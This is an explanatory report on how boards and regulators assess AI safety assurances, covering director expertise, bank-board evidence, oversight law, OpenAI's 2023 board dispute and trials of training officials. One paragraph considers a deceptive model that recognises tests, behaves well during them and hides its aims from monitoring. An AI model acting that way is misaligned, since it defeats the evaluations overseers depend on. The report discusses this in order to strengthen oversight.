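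Surveys of trust often don't distinguish between whether people trust a system and whether it is reliable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable AI systems were and how much people trusted them. That correlation cannot show whether the systems deserved the trust. Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a carbon footprint calculator. The residents appreciated the detailed account of its data and methods, but they trusted it mainly because they believed that researchers had built it and that no company stood to profit.

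The experiments on choosing experts are better evidence about trust in people. Some show that shared views and a confident manner sway people's choices. The studies of circular explanations fall between the two kinds of trust, since readers judged the text without knowing who had written it. None of this research tested a board weighing a developer's explanation of an AI system's safety, which involves both kinds. Mishra and colleagues' result makes it reasonable to expect that more explanation would produce more approvals, but how much it would improve those approvals is unknown.

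### Does anyone need to see inside the model?

Some people would respond by asking for deeper explanations. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out how it produces its outputs. If they could show a regulator exactly how a model worked, she might seem to have the best possible reason to trust it.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, May 2026) argues that this would answer a different question from the one she has to decide.

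1. A model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. In a field experiment, consultants using AI did better on many tasks, but on one that was beyond the AI's abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than consultants without it.
2. Permission should therefore apply to a particular use of a model, and knowledge of how the model works does not establish who will monitor that use or who will answer for mistakes.
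3. Societies already allow experts to work without knowing how their minds reach each decision. A surgeon needs qualifications, supervised practice and insurance, and can lose her licence, but nobody asks for a theory of her brain.
4. Insight does not guarantee control. In one clinical study, there was a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal signals and how the model's outputs dealt with them.

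Konrad and colleagues would instead require six things of each use: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a named person or organisation responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and conditions for withdrawing permission. They would not permit a use that lacks any one of these, however strong the others are. A director could apply this to the customer-service agent without studying machine learning. She would ask, for example, how a customer can challenge a refused refund, and how many wrong refunds in a week would make the company switch the agent off.

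The best reply is that a model may be deceptive. If it recognises tests, it may behave well in all of them, and monitoring will catch it only after it has misbehaved, which could be too late. Surgeons rarely pose this problem, because people have long experience of how other people behave when nobody is watching. If a model were hiding its aims, evidence from its internal workings might be the only early warning. Konrad and colleagues accept that such evidence may be the most direct sign of deceptive aims and is necessary where nothing else is reliable, but they deny that every use of a model should depend on it.

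That seems right for a shop's refund agent, whose worst mistakes are small and visible. It seems less adequate for the most capable models, because the six requirements don't include evidence from inside the model. A developer could satisfy all six on paper without anyone having looked for hidden aims. The proposal would be stronger if independent checks of such models had to include a search inside the model whenever tests of behaviour were inconclusive. The regulator would still not have to understand the search herself, but she would need to know whether anyone had done it and how often the method finds deception that researchers have planted.

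### Using AI to read the assurances

Directors and officials increasingly have AI tools that can explain technical documents to them. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, six in ten used AI at least once a day, and 27% said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025.

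AI use in boardrooms is harder to measure. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey of governance staff, mainly company secretaries and lawyers, at 92 public companies. Of the respondents, 71% did not know whether directors had used AI for meeting-related work in the past six months. Nearly half of the companies did not expressly support such use, and 51% had no policy on it for the board. Only 8% had told directors to have a person review AI output, or to check its sources or accuracy.

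Supporters of AI in the boardroom expect it to improve oversight. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that AI will make boards less dependent on management for analysis. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), a director at one company uses an AI tool to argue against every proposed acquisition, and another director now asks questions that would never have come up before. These uses are sensible, but Jørgensen and several of the people Birchall quotes work for companies that sell software to boards. Neither article measures whether directors make better decisions.

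*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who received AI advice at random became more confident in the AI. Those who relied on it more also became more confident in themselves. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people spot incorrect answers, and other research in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answers. A director therefore gains little from a footnote in an AI summary unless she opens the source.

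AI tools are probably most useful to directors for putting technical claims into plain language. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score of 85% on a benchmark means little to most people. A director could ask the tool what the test items looked like, what a wrong answer would mean for a customer, and which page of the vendor's papers supports its reply, then read that page herself. She could also ask it to list every term the papers leave undefined, such as "critical failures". If it misses something, she is no worse off, provided she does not take a short list as evidence that the papers are sound.

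If the vendor's agent and the director's assistant run on the same model, they may have the same blind spots, so the assistant's approval would be weak evidence. Using a different developer's model reduces that risk but does not remove it. Either assistant would also have only the papers that management chose to send, so the director would still have to ask about any tests the vendor had left out.

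## Do boards with technical expertise oversee risk better?

A director who has built AI systems might notice that a vendor's papers leave out an obvious test. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their board had to strengthen its AI skills to oversee the company more effectively. Yet only 27% considered specialised expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, very important when choosing a new director, while 81% said the same of fitting in with the board's culture and ways of working.

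PwC sees a disconnect between these answers, and some of its other results support that. Among directors who wanted a colleague replaced, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier, but only 36% said their board considered skill gaps when planning board succession. Still, a board can consistently want more AI skills without wanting an AI specialist if it plans to train its current directors. It may have little choice, because boards appoint few new directors. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2026) counted 364 new independent directors at the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, which was the lowest number in a decade and less than one per board.

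### How many boards have an AI expert?

Published estimates of how many boards have AI expertise differ greatly. Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 68% of S&P 500 boards have at least one non-executive director with an "AI skill". The data come from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, which applies that label to any director whose company discloses that they have prior experience in AI, machine learning or a related topic.

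The index company MSCI used a stricter definition of expertise. In *Enhancing AI Governance*, Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood counted only people with substantial professional or academic experience of AI, and did not accept a bachelor's degree or time on other boards. They found at least one expert on 25% of 1,120 boards in June 2025, up from 15% at the end of 2021. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in April 2026 that disclosure of AI expertise among S&P 500 directors had reached only 2.7%, compared with 51% for technology and 27% for cybersecurity. Its press release describes the 51% once as a share of directors and once as a share of companies, so the 2.7% could be either.

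| Source | Companies | What counts as AI expertise | Boards with an expert | Directors who are experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | S&P 500 | Any disclosed experience in AI or a related topic | 68% | 17% |
| Tufford and colleagues, June 2025 | 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries | Substantial professional or academic experience | 25% | 2% |
| The Conference Board, December 2025 | S&P 500 | Expertise that the company discloses | 2.7% of boards or of directors | 2.7% of boards or of directors |

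Differing definitions probably explain most of the gap. A retired executive who once oversaw a data project could have an "AI skill" by the first row's definition but no expertise by the second's. Companies often describe their directors' skills loosely, and some investors told EY that listing "technology" as a skill may no longer be specific enough.

Companies also don't disclose everything their boards do about AI. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 8% of 3,048 US companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI, but more than 62% of the directors in NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) said their full board set aside time to discuss it. Surveys also disagree about how well boards understand AI. Of 130 executives The Conference Board surveyed, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI and 51% called it moderately fluent. In a McKinsey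 survey cited in Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*, 66% of directors said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI.

Tufford and colleagues also asked whether boards give their experts any influence. They counted an expert as "integrated" if she was independent, either owned at least $150,000 of the company's shares or was subject to a share-ownership policy, sat on fewer than four boards, and held a leadership role or a seat on a main committee. Only 14% of boards had such an expert. That is 14 of every 25 boards with AI expertise, which contradicts their conclusion that most such boards have failed to integrate it.

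Nobody observed these experts at work, either. A seat on the pay committee meets the last condition, but a seat on a technology committee apparently doesn't unless that committee also oversees risk. OpenAI's GPT-5 identified the experts from directors' biographies. It was 97% accurate against a manual check of 254 of them, but experts are so rare that labelling nobody an expert would have scored about the same.

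### One expert or a better-informed board

The case for appointing an expert is that a director who understands the technology and owes nothing to management or the vendor can tell when an answer is evasive. In *Board Oversight of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, April 2026), Gesser, Juergens and Regner accept that the right candidate may be worth having but list several problems. Few people combine deep AI expertise with the other qualities a public company needs in a director. Many of those who do have made their careers at technology firms, so they may own shares in AI developers or have business links with the company's suppliers. The expert also takes a seat that could have gone to someone who understands another serious risk.

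Their main worry is that the other directors may defer to the expert, stop challenging management and lose their reason to learn about AI. Tufford and colleagues share this worry, and investors who discussed their findings in April 2026 suggested that the minimum level of AI literacy among directors might matter more than having a specialist. Corporate Board Member's *5 Reasons Your Board Doesn't Need An AI Specialist* recommends that boards invest in literacy instead of a specialist. Companies are divided. In The Conference Board's survey, 26% of executives said their company would focus on AI education for the board or on AI training, and 21% planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise.

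Deferring to an expert harms a board's decisions only if the other directors know enough to improve on her judgement. Suppose an expert judges 80% of AI purchases correctly and her eight colleagues each judge 60% correctly. If they all vote as she does, the board is right 80% of the time. If they each vote on their own judgement and the majority wins, it is right 78% of the time, so deferring to her does no harm. But if the colleagues improve to 65%, independent voting makes the board right 86% of the time. These figures assume that the directors' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely when they have all read the same papers from management.

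A board can get some of both benefits by asking everyone to write down a view before the expert speaks, much as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case first read it alone. The expert would then have to explain why she disagreed with them, and the others might learn something.

Having several knowledgeable directors may also help. Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* describes MIT research in which companies with three or more technologically knowledgeable directors did better financially than companies with none, but companies with one or two did not. One board chair recalled that when there were two, "they talked mostly to each other", but that with three, digital matters became part of every board conversation. This account of how meetings work is believable, though the financial result needs more scrutiny.

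### What the studies of AI-savvy companies measured

Woerner and her colleagues used software to search the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US companies for words related to AI and other new technologies. They called a board digitally and AI savvy if at least three directors had such words in their biographies, and 26% of boards qualified. These companies' return on equity, which is annual profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company, averaged 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, the most quoted number in this debate. The other companies averaged 3.8 points below theirs.

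Successful companies may find it easier to recruit fashionable directors. The companies with savvy boards were also much larger, with market values averaging $15.5 billion above their industry's average, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. The biographies and the financial results came from the same period, 2021 to early 2024, so the comparison cannot show whether the savvy boards or the better results came first.

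The results also depend on the choice of words. In 2019, the MIT researchers used an older list and found that 24% of boards were digitally savvy and that their companies performed about 30% better on several measures. When they applied the same list in 2024, 72% of boards qualified and the link with performance had disappeared. It returned when they updated the words. They infer that the older skills have become standard and that boards must keep up. Alternatively, the companies doing best at any given time may tend to have directors whose biographies mention whatever is new.

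Return on equity is a particularly poor guide to safety, because a company can raise it by taking more risk. Suppose a company earns $10 million on $100 million of shareholders' money, a return of 10%. It borrows $50 million at 4% interest and uses the money to buy back half its shares. Ignoring tax, profit falls to $8 million, but shareholders' money falls to $50 million, so the return rises to 16%. The company is no better run, and it now has less of shareholders' money to absorb losses in a bad year.

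*AI Literacy for the top management* (Pinski, Hofmann and Benlian, 2024) studied 6,986 executives and counted them as AI-literate if their LinkedIn profiles in 2022 listed at least one of 71 AI skills. Companies with a larger share of AI-literate executives wrote more about AI in their annual reports or, for start-ups, in their LinkedIn posts. More of their job advertisements also asked for AI skills. This study, too, did not measure safety.

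Pinski and colleagues allowed for differences in industry, company size and general interest in computing, so these probably don't fully explain the link. But they searched for the same AI terms in the profiles, the reports and the advertisements, so the link may partly reflect some companies' tendency to mention AI in all three. They studied management teams, although MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Executives Can’t Get Comfortable With AI*, a popular article that draws on the research, refers to boards.

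Neither study counted accidents, harmed customers, or unsafe products that a board had stopped. A company could score very well in both studies by hiring hundreds of engineers and rushing out a profitable AI agent, even if that agent leaked customers' records.

### What bankers on bank boards did before 2008

Banks provide better evidence, because the crisis that began in 2007 tested hundreds of boards at once and caused losses that researchers could measure. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, scored 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks on education, financial experience and management experience. They found that banks whose boards had less financial competence lost more.

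State-owned banks had the least competent boards by this measure. The Landesbanken, a group of regional public banks, held 21% of German banking assets but suffered 43% of the write-downs, according to a VoxEU article by the same researchers. However, they also differed from other banks in ways unrelated to their boards. Until 2005, for example, state guarantees let them borrow unusually cheaply, which gave them a lot of money to invest.

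The pattern in American banks was almost the opposite. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* (2010), they reported that the effect was strongest in large banks, where boards with more experts also kept smaller capital buffers against losses.

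The experts may have understood the risks. Shareholders keep the profits when a bank's gamble succeeds, while deposit insurance and government rescues cover part of the loss when it fails. A director who works for the shareholders and understands finance may therefore encourage more risk. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked the experts to approve whatever they wanted. They caution that banks already inclined to take risks may have sought out financial experts, and might have done even worse without the experts.

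This result matters for AI because it separates what directors know from what motivates them. A director of an AI developer who understands models deeply may see sooner than her colleagues both the dangers of models and how much a new one could earn. Appointing her makes the board better informed, but she may use what she knows to argue for an earlier release.

Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, reviewed later research from many countries and concluded that board competence is associated with better performance. The results in their table of studies are more mixed, and the table omits the paper by Minton and colleagues. In China, financial experience on the board was associated with higher returns, but management experience was associated with lower ones. A study of Indian banks found no clear effect. Two Portuguese studies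 linked better-educated boards to higher returns on equity but lower returns on assets, a pattern that more borrowing would produce.

Hau and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of causation but consider it very plausible, because they see no reason why successful banks would pay for competent boards that contributed nothing. However, successful banks may have competent boards because good directors prefer to join well-run banks. Expertise also has to be in the right subject. They quote a Swiss journalist's complaint that Credit Suisse, which nearly collapsed in 2023, had appointed a pioneer of self-driving cars to its board in 2015 when it was short of people who knew banking.

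#### Committees and risk staff

After the crisis, the US Congress tried to improve boards through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. As *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains, the act required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors by July 2015. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2026) that banks forced to set up a committee did not become less risky. Banks that had chosen to have one before the law were less risky, especially if the committee's members knew more about risk.

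Banks that set up committees voluntarily may have done so because they were already careful. Stulz and colleagues also interviewed people involved and learned that the committees actively monitor management, but that tasks required by regulators limit how much they can do. Another analysis of the same law found that committees did reduce risk, so the effect of the mandate remains in dispute.

The results are more consistent for the people who measure risk inside a bank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to rare, very large losses. *Risk governance*, another study of US banks, found better performance at banks whose boards had formally decided how much risk to accept. These are correlations too,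 but a board can adopt both practices without appointing an expert. The directors considering the customer-service agent could set a limit on wrong refunds and have someone outside the sales department count them.

### Cybersecurity experts and breaches

Cybersecurity resembles AI safety more closely than banking does, because the threat changes quickly and few directors can check the defences themselves. The accounting researcher Julia Higgs and colleagues reported in 2016 that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to have reported a breach than companies without one. The link was mainly due to recently formed committees and weakened as committees became established. Some boards may have set up a committee because they already knew they had a problem, and a company that looks harder for breaches will find and report more.

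Expertise among executives looked more helpful in a 2013 study by Juhee Kwon, Jackie Ulmer and Tawei Wang, in which companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to suffer reported breaches. A 2024 report by Bitsight, which rates companies' security, and Diligent, which sells software to boards, suggests that an expert's position matters. Companies with a cybersecurity expert on the audit or risk committee had an average security rating of 700, compared with 580 where the expert sat only on the full board. Companies that put an expert on one of these committees probably also take security more seriously in other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the expert's position.

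The US Securities and Exchange Commission considered making public companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the requirement from its final rules in 2023, after accepting that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee technical work without being specialists. Any future count of AI incidents will be skewed in the same way as counts of breaches, because more observant companies will report more of them.

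### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law, which governs many of the largest US companies, does not require directors to be technical experts. The duty of oversight requires only a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks. Shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing poor judgement, and most of these cases fail.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by Delaware's Supreme Court in 2019, is a well-known exception. Three people died in 2015 after a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries ice cream. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems. Managers had received worrying test results that never appeared in the board's minutes. The court let the case go ahead because food safety was critical to a company that made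 only food. The directors could have put listeria on the agenda without knowing any microbiology.

In 2021, a lower Delaware court allowed a similar case to proceed against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and employees had no way to get safety complaints to the directors. Yet this board knew a good deal about aviation. Its members at the time of the first crash included an aerospace engineer, a former airline head and a former head of General Electric's aircraft engine business.

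The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial. As part of the settlement, Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson who would hear concerns from employees doing certification work for the regulator. If the complaint was accurate, the ombudsperson addressed a more serious gap than the new director did.

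Technology cases can be harder for shareholders to win. Hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds in 2020, and shareholders alleged that its full board had heard no report on cybersecurity in the two years before. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2022 because poor oversight of a business risk did not by itself amount to bad faith. The law firm Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* advises directors that they have a duty to set up and monitor AI governance, particularly where AI is a mission-critical risk. AI is plainly such a risk for a company that develops advanced models, but less obviously so for a shop that uses an agent to answer questions about refunds.

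Directors may also rely on other people. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's company law, they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from officers or from experts whom the company has selected with reasonable care. They must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence. Gesser and colleagues explain that this gives directors a defence against claims of carelessness. A board that asked three competent reviewers about the customer-service agent and honestly believed them would be in a fairly strong legal position, even if the reviewers turned out to be wrong. The board would have no report to rely on if it had never arranged to hear about the risk.

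The law therefore sets a low standard. It protects directors who consulted a suitable expert, whether or not they understood the answer, so they can meet the standard and still approve an unsafe product.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Few boards have had more technical knowledge. The four directors who removed him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the world's best-known AI researchers; Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, who ran a technology company; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

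Toner said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. As a result, she said, they could not tell how well those processes were working.

The journalist Keach Hagey describes an example in her 2025 book, *The Optimist*. Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, according to Hagey, a director found out that Microsoft had tested the unreleased model in India without the panel's approval. Nobody had told the board, and the director heard about the test only because an employee mentioned it in a hallway.

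OpenAI's account is different. After Altman returned, a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that they had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, later wrote that ChatGPT had used a type of model that had already been available for more than eight months.

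These accounts conflict over whether safety was at stake, and outsiders cannot settle the matter because OpenAI did not publish the full WilmerHale report. But neither Toner nor the company blames the directors for not understanding AI. Toner says management did not give them information it should have, while the company says they did not gather enough before they acted. Sutskever's 2025 deposition gives the company's criticism some support. He said that much of the evidence in his memo against Altman came from one colleague, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

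The directors also misjudged the response to Altman's firing. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A director with experience of investors and staff might have foreseen this better than another machine-learning researcher.

In 2024, OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, to its board and made him chair of a safety committee with the power to delay releases. He could question researchers about an evaluation in more depth than most directors could, and his committee could act on the answers. Earlier, when Toner asked to see the three approvals, she had needed only the authority to ask and a reason to doubt what she had heard, not training in machine learning.

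## Does training change what decision makers do?

A company that cannot recruit a machine-learning professor can still train its existing directors. A course may teach a director, for example, that 300 tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. It may also make her more confident about judging AI products, and change her stated intentions, so that she says she would insist on a supervised trial before any purchase. It may also change her decision in an actual purchase, when managers want an answer and a competitor has already bought the product.

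Most researchers measure knowledge, confidence or intentions rather than decisions, because questionnaires are cheap and real decisions are rare, slow and often confidential. But a course can improve one of these without improving the others. None of the trials described here measured an actual decision to deploy an AI system, and none tested an AI course for directors, officials or legislative staff. The closest evidence comes from courses for officials on statistics, economics and policy research.

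### Knowledge and confidence

A course can raise test scores. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) reports a trial of an online course in behavioural economics for public officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. The researchers randomly assigned officials to take a seven-question test either before or after the course. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, which puts the average official in that group above about 81% of those tested beforehand. People who dropped out may never have taken the later test, which would inflate the result, but comparisons of the same people's scores also showed gains. The researchers left the effect on policy to future research.

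Confidence can rise without a clear gain in knowledge. In July 2025, a UK government unit ran a five-day course to train civil service analysts to teach colleagues how to evaluate policies, and randomly assigned some applicants to wait. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025) found that those who attended were about one point more confident about teaching on a five-point scale. They also did better on a test of evaluation methods, but this could have been due to chance. These analysts already knew the subject and had just practised teaching it, so their extra confidence may have been justified. The same pattern would be more worrying in a course on AI for directors, who would start out knowing much less.

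Even people who can recognise weak evidence may still act on it. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* describes three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave less weight to imprecise estimates and mere correlations, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When a study reported a large effect, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally, and more professional politicians were no better at judging it. In another experiment, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, found that the size of a programme's effect and its fit with local conditions most influenced policymakers' recommendations. A vendor that advertises a 90% drop in complaints could therefore persuade a director who can explain why the vendor's study was poor.

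### An econometrics course in Pakistan

One trial followed trainees through to their official decisions. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with an academy in Pakistan that trains elite civil servants. The trainees were new recruits, about 27 years old on average, who had passed a very competitive exam. However, the paper calls them deputy ministers, and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as well past the start of their careers.

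In October 2020, the officials chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics*, by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, explains how to tell whether a policy caused a result and treats randomised trials as the ideal. *Mindsight*, by Daniel Siegel, is a self-help book that served as a placebo, so that both groups would do similar work and compete for similar prizes.

A lottery then decided which book each official got. Officials who had chosen the econometrics book had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who had chosen the self-help book had an 85% chance of getting theirs. Officials who already liked statistics were therefore more likely to end up in the econometrics group, which could have made the course look more effective than it was, so the researchers adjusted for each official's original choice when they compared the groups.

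Each official wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book and one applying it to the job. In March 2021 they attended an online workshop, where the best essay writers gave presentations, everyone watched a lecture by an author of their book, and the group discussed how to use it at work. Few boards could demand this much of their directors, but the officials had strong reasons to make an effort. The workshop counted for 5% of their graduation requirements, their grades went on their permanent records, and the top essays won vouchers worth up to $150.

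#### The choice before and after the evidence

Two months after the workshop, the researchers asked the officials to imagine running a poor district with money either to treat schoolchildren for intestinal worms or to install computer labs in schools. The two projects would cost about the same. The researchers recommended the computer labs, so that anyone who was merely trying to please them would choose against the evidence shown next.

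After choosing, the officials read a short summary of a randomised trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later, and then they chose again. The share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80% among those who had taken the econometrics course. Officials in the placebo group hardly changed their beliefs on average, and some changed them in the opposite direction from the evidence.

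Only trained officials who had expected an effect below 13% switched to deworming. The others understandably did not, since they had just learned that it worked less well than they thought. But they did not switch away from it either, so the course may have made officials better at acting on good news about a policy than on disappointing news.

The researchers also asked how much public money the officials would spend on three kinds of information: a randomised trial, data comparing schools that already had the projects, and advice from a senior official. The table gives the average answers in Pakistani rupees (about 156 to the US dollar).

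| Information | Placebo group would spend | Difference with econometrics training |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reading the trial summary** | | |
| Randomised trial | 225,000 | +757,000 (+337%) |
| Comparison of schools | 110,000 | −54,000 (−49%) |
| Senior official's advice | 168,000 | +10,000 (+6%) |
| **After reading it** | | |
| Randomised trial | 929,000 | +1,391,000 (+150%) |
| Comparison of schools | 94,000 | −35,000 (−37%) |
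| Senior official's advice | 116,000 | −2,000 (−2%) |

The 300% increase that Mehmood and colleagues report in their summary is rounded from the first row. After everyone had read a paragraph about a successful trial, the percentage increase from training was half as large, because reading it had quadrupled the placebo group's figure, to almost the level the trained officials had reached beforehand. None of the officials had to pay anything, however, and a few very large answers could have had a big effect on these averages.

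The course had no detectable effect on demand for a senior official's advice, but the estimate is imprecise. When demand was measured before the officials read the summary, the effect could have been anything from a fall of half to a rise of 60%. The drop in demand for the comparison of schools is clearer, but it is less impressive than it looks because the officials had already learned from the question what those data showed.

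#### What the officials did a year later

The latest results are in conference slides with the same title as the paper, where Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) separate the imaginary choice from recommendations the officials made in their real jobs. One year after the course, trained officials were twice as likely as the others to recommend funding for the policy supported by a trial, and they recommended three times as much money.

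This was a single policy, deworming. In the study's public registration, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) describe the outcome as requests to Pakistan's finance ministry and list two comparison policies, renovating schools and renovating orphanages. The officials had read no trial about either, and the course did not affect funding for those two policies. This suggests the trained officials were responding to the evidence they had read rather than simply asking for more money.

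The researchers registered this study in December 2022, six months after Mehmood (2022) reported in a conference abstract that the trained officials were twice as likely to choose the policy and had tripled its funding. Registration normally protects readers from researchers who look at many outcomes and report the best ones, but only if it comes before the results.

It is also unclear how many officials dropped out. In the paper, Mehmood and colleagues write in one place that they lost essentially nobody and in another that they lost roughly 10%. According to the slides, 190 of 213 officials took part, a loss of 11%, which fits the second figure. The main results on spending cover only 180 officials, so 15% are missing, yet an appendix puts dropout on those questions at about 6%. The researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the two groups, so the missing officials probably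 do not account for effects this large.

#### Did they learn to judge evidence?

The officials learned some econometrics. They scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than the placebo group in the academy's regular research methods assessment and about 0.5 higher in public policy, while their teamwork scores did not change. But the deworming exercise only tested whether they would act on a randomised trial, so it doesn't show whether they could tell a good trial from a bad one.

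The summary they read misreported the published study, which followed Kenyan schoolchildren into adulthood and found higher earnings among people who had received two to three additional years of deworming treatment. The summary described the additional years of treatment as up to three additional years of schooling, which would be an astonishing result for a cheap pill. Trained officials were more willing than others to act on this summary. They may have been right about deworming, but they had learned to trust a label that can also appear on a careless or dishonest summary.

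A second experiment could show whether an econometrics course helps people tell strong evidence from weak. Half of the 230 Pakistani tax officers in the experiment took the course. Some officers read a randomised study showing that reminder letters increase tax payments, and others read a study that found only a correlation. If the course works as intended, trained officers should respond more to the randomised study. As of January 2023, the researchers had collected the data but not analysed them.

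Directors would need a somewhat different course. Safety evidence about AI comes mostly from tests, attacks, monitoring and accidents, and seldom from the randomised trials that the Pakistani officials learned to value. A director who had learned only to ask for a randomised trial might dismiss the rest.

### Two hours for local politicians

Boards and legislators are more likely to agree to an afternoon of training than to months of writing essays. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) tested a two-hour online course with 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They adapted the course from material the European Commission's research centre had developed to help local politicians use scientific evidence.

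The politicians signed up for a time slot without knowing which course they would get. The researchers then randomly assigned them to the course on evidence or to a placebo course of the same length on citizens' assemblies, so that politicians who were especially keen on evidence couldn't choose the first.

The course improved the politicians' statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political constraints still affected how they used that evidence. A councillor may understand that a popular programme does not work and still vote for it because her party promised it. Directors face similar commercial constraints, such as a sales target that depends on launching an AI product this year.

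*Increasing Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, a 2025 conference abstract by the same researchers, describes a less artificial test. Seven months after the course, they sent participants a seemingly unrelated invitation to join a platform that connects policymakers with researchers. Because the politicians did not know the invitation was a test, joining would show some lasting interest, but not that they would vote differently. The abstract does not report how many joined, but it does report that the course made participants see finding academic partners as a bigger obstacle than they had thought.

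The trial ran from April 2024 to January 2025, but the researchers did not register it until July 2026, so, as in Pakistan, the registration cannot show which outcomes they had planned to report. The random assignment and placebo course are still good reasons to believe the politicians learned something. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and the trial does not show that they governed better afterwards.

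### Can information work without a course?

Some decisions may need only a relevant fact at the right time. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, whose mayors have considerable power over local policy. In one experiment, they told a random group of mayors about research showing reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

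The researchers measured what the municipalities did, not just what the mayors said they would do. But the decision was unusually easy, because reminder letters are cheap, bring in money, and can be stopped if they don't work. The mayors also didn't have to judge whether the research was sound, because the researchers had chosen it for them. A board deciding on an AI agent rarely gets one clear, relevant finding from people with no financial stake in its decision.

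Information about AI can also affect opinions that it has little to do with. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom to watch one of three two-minute videos. One covered research on how AI raises productivity, another covered research on how it may displace workers, and the third, which was neutral, gave basic facts about AI companies.

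The video about jobs reduced managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the neutral group's average. Managers who watched it also planned to employ slightly fewer people, so they were not planning to hire staff in place of AI. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers were already optimistic, but it made managers who were less familiar with AI more willing to promote it.

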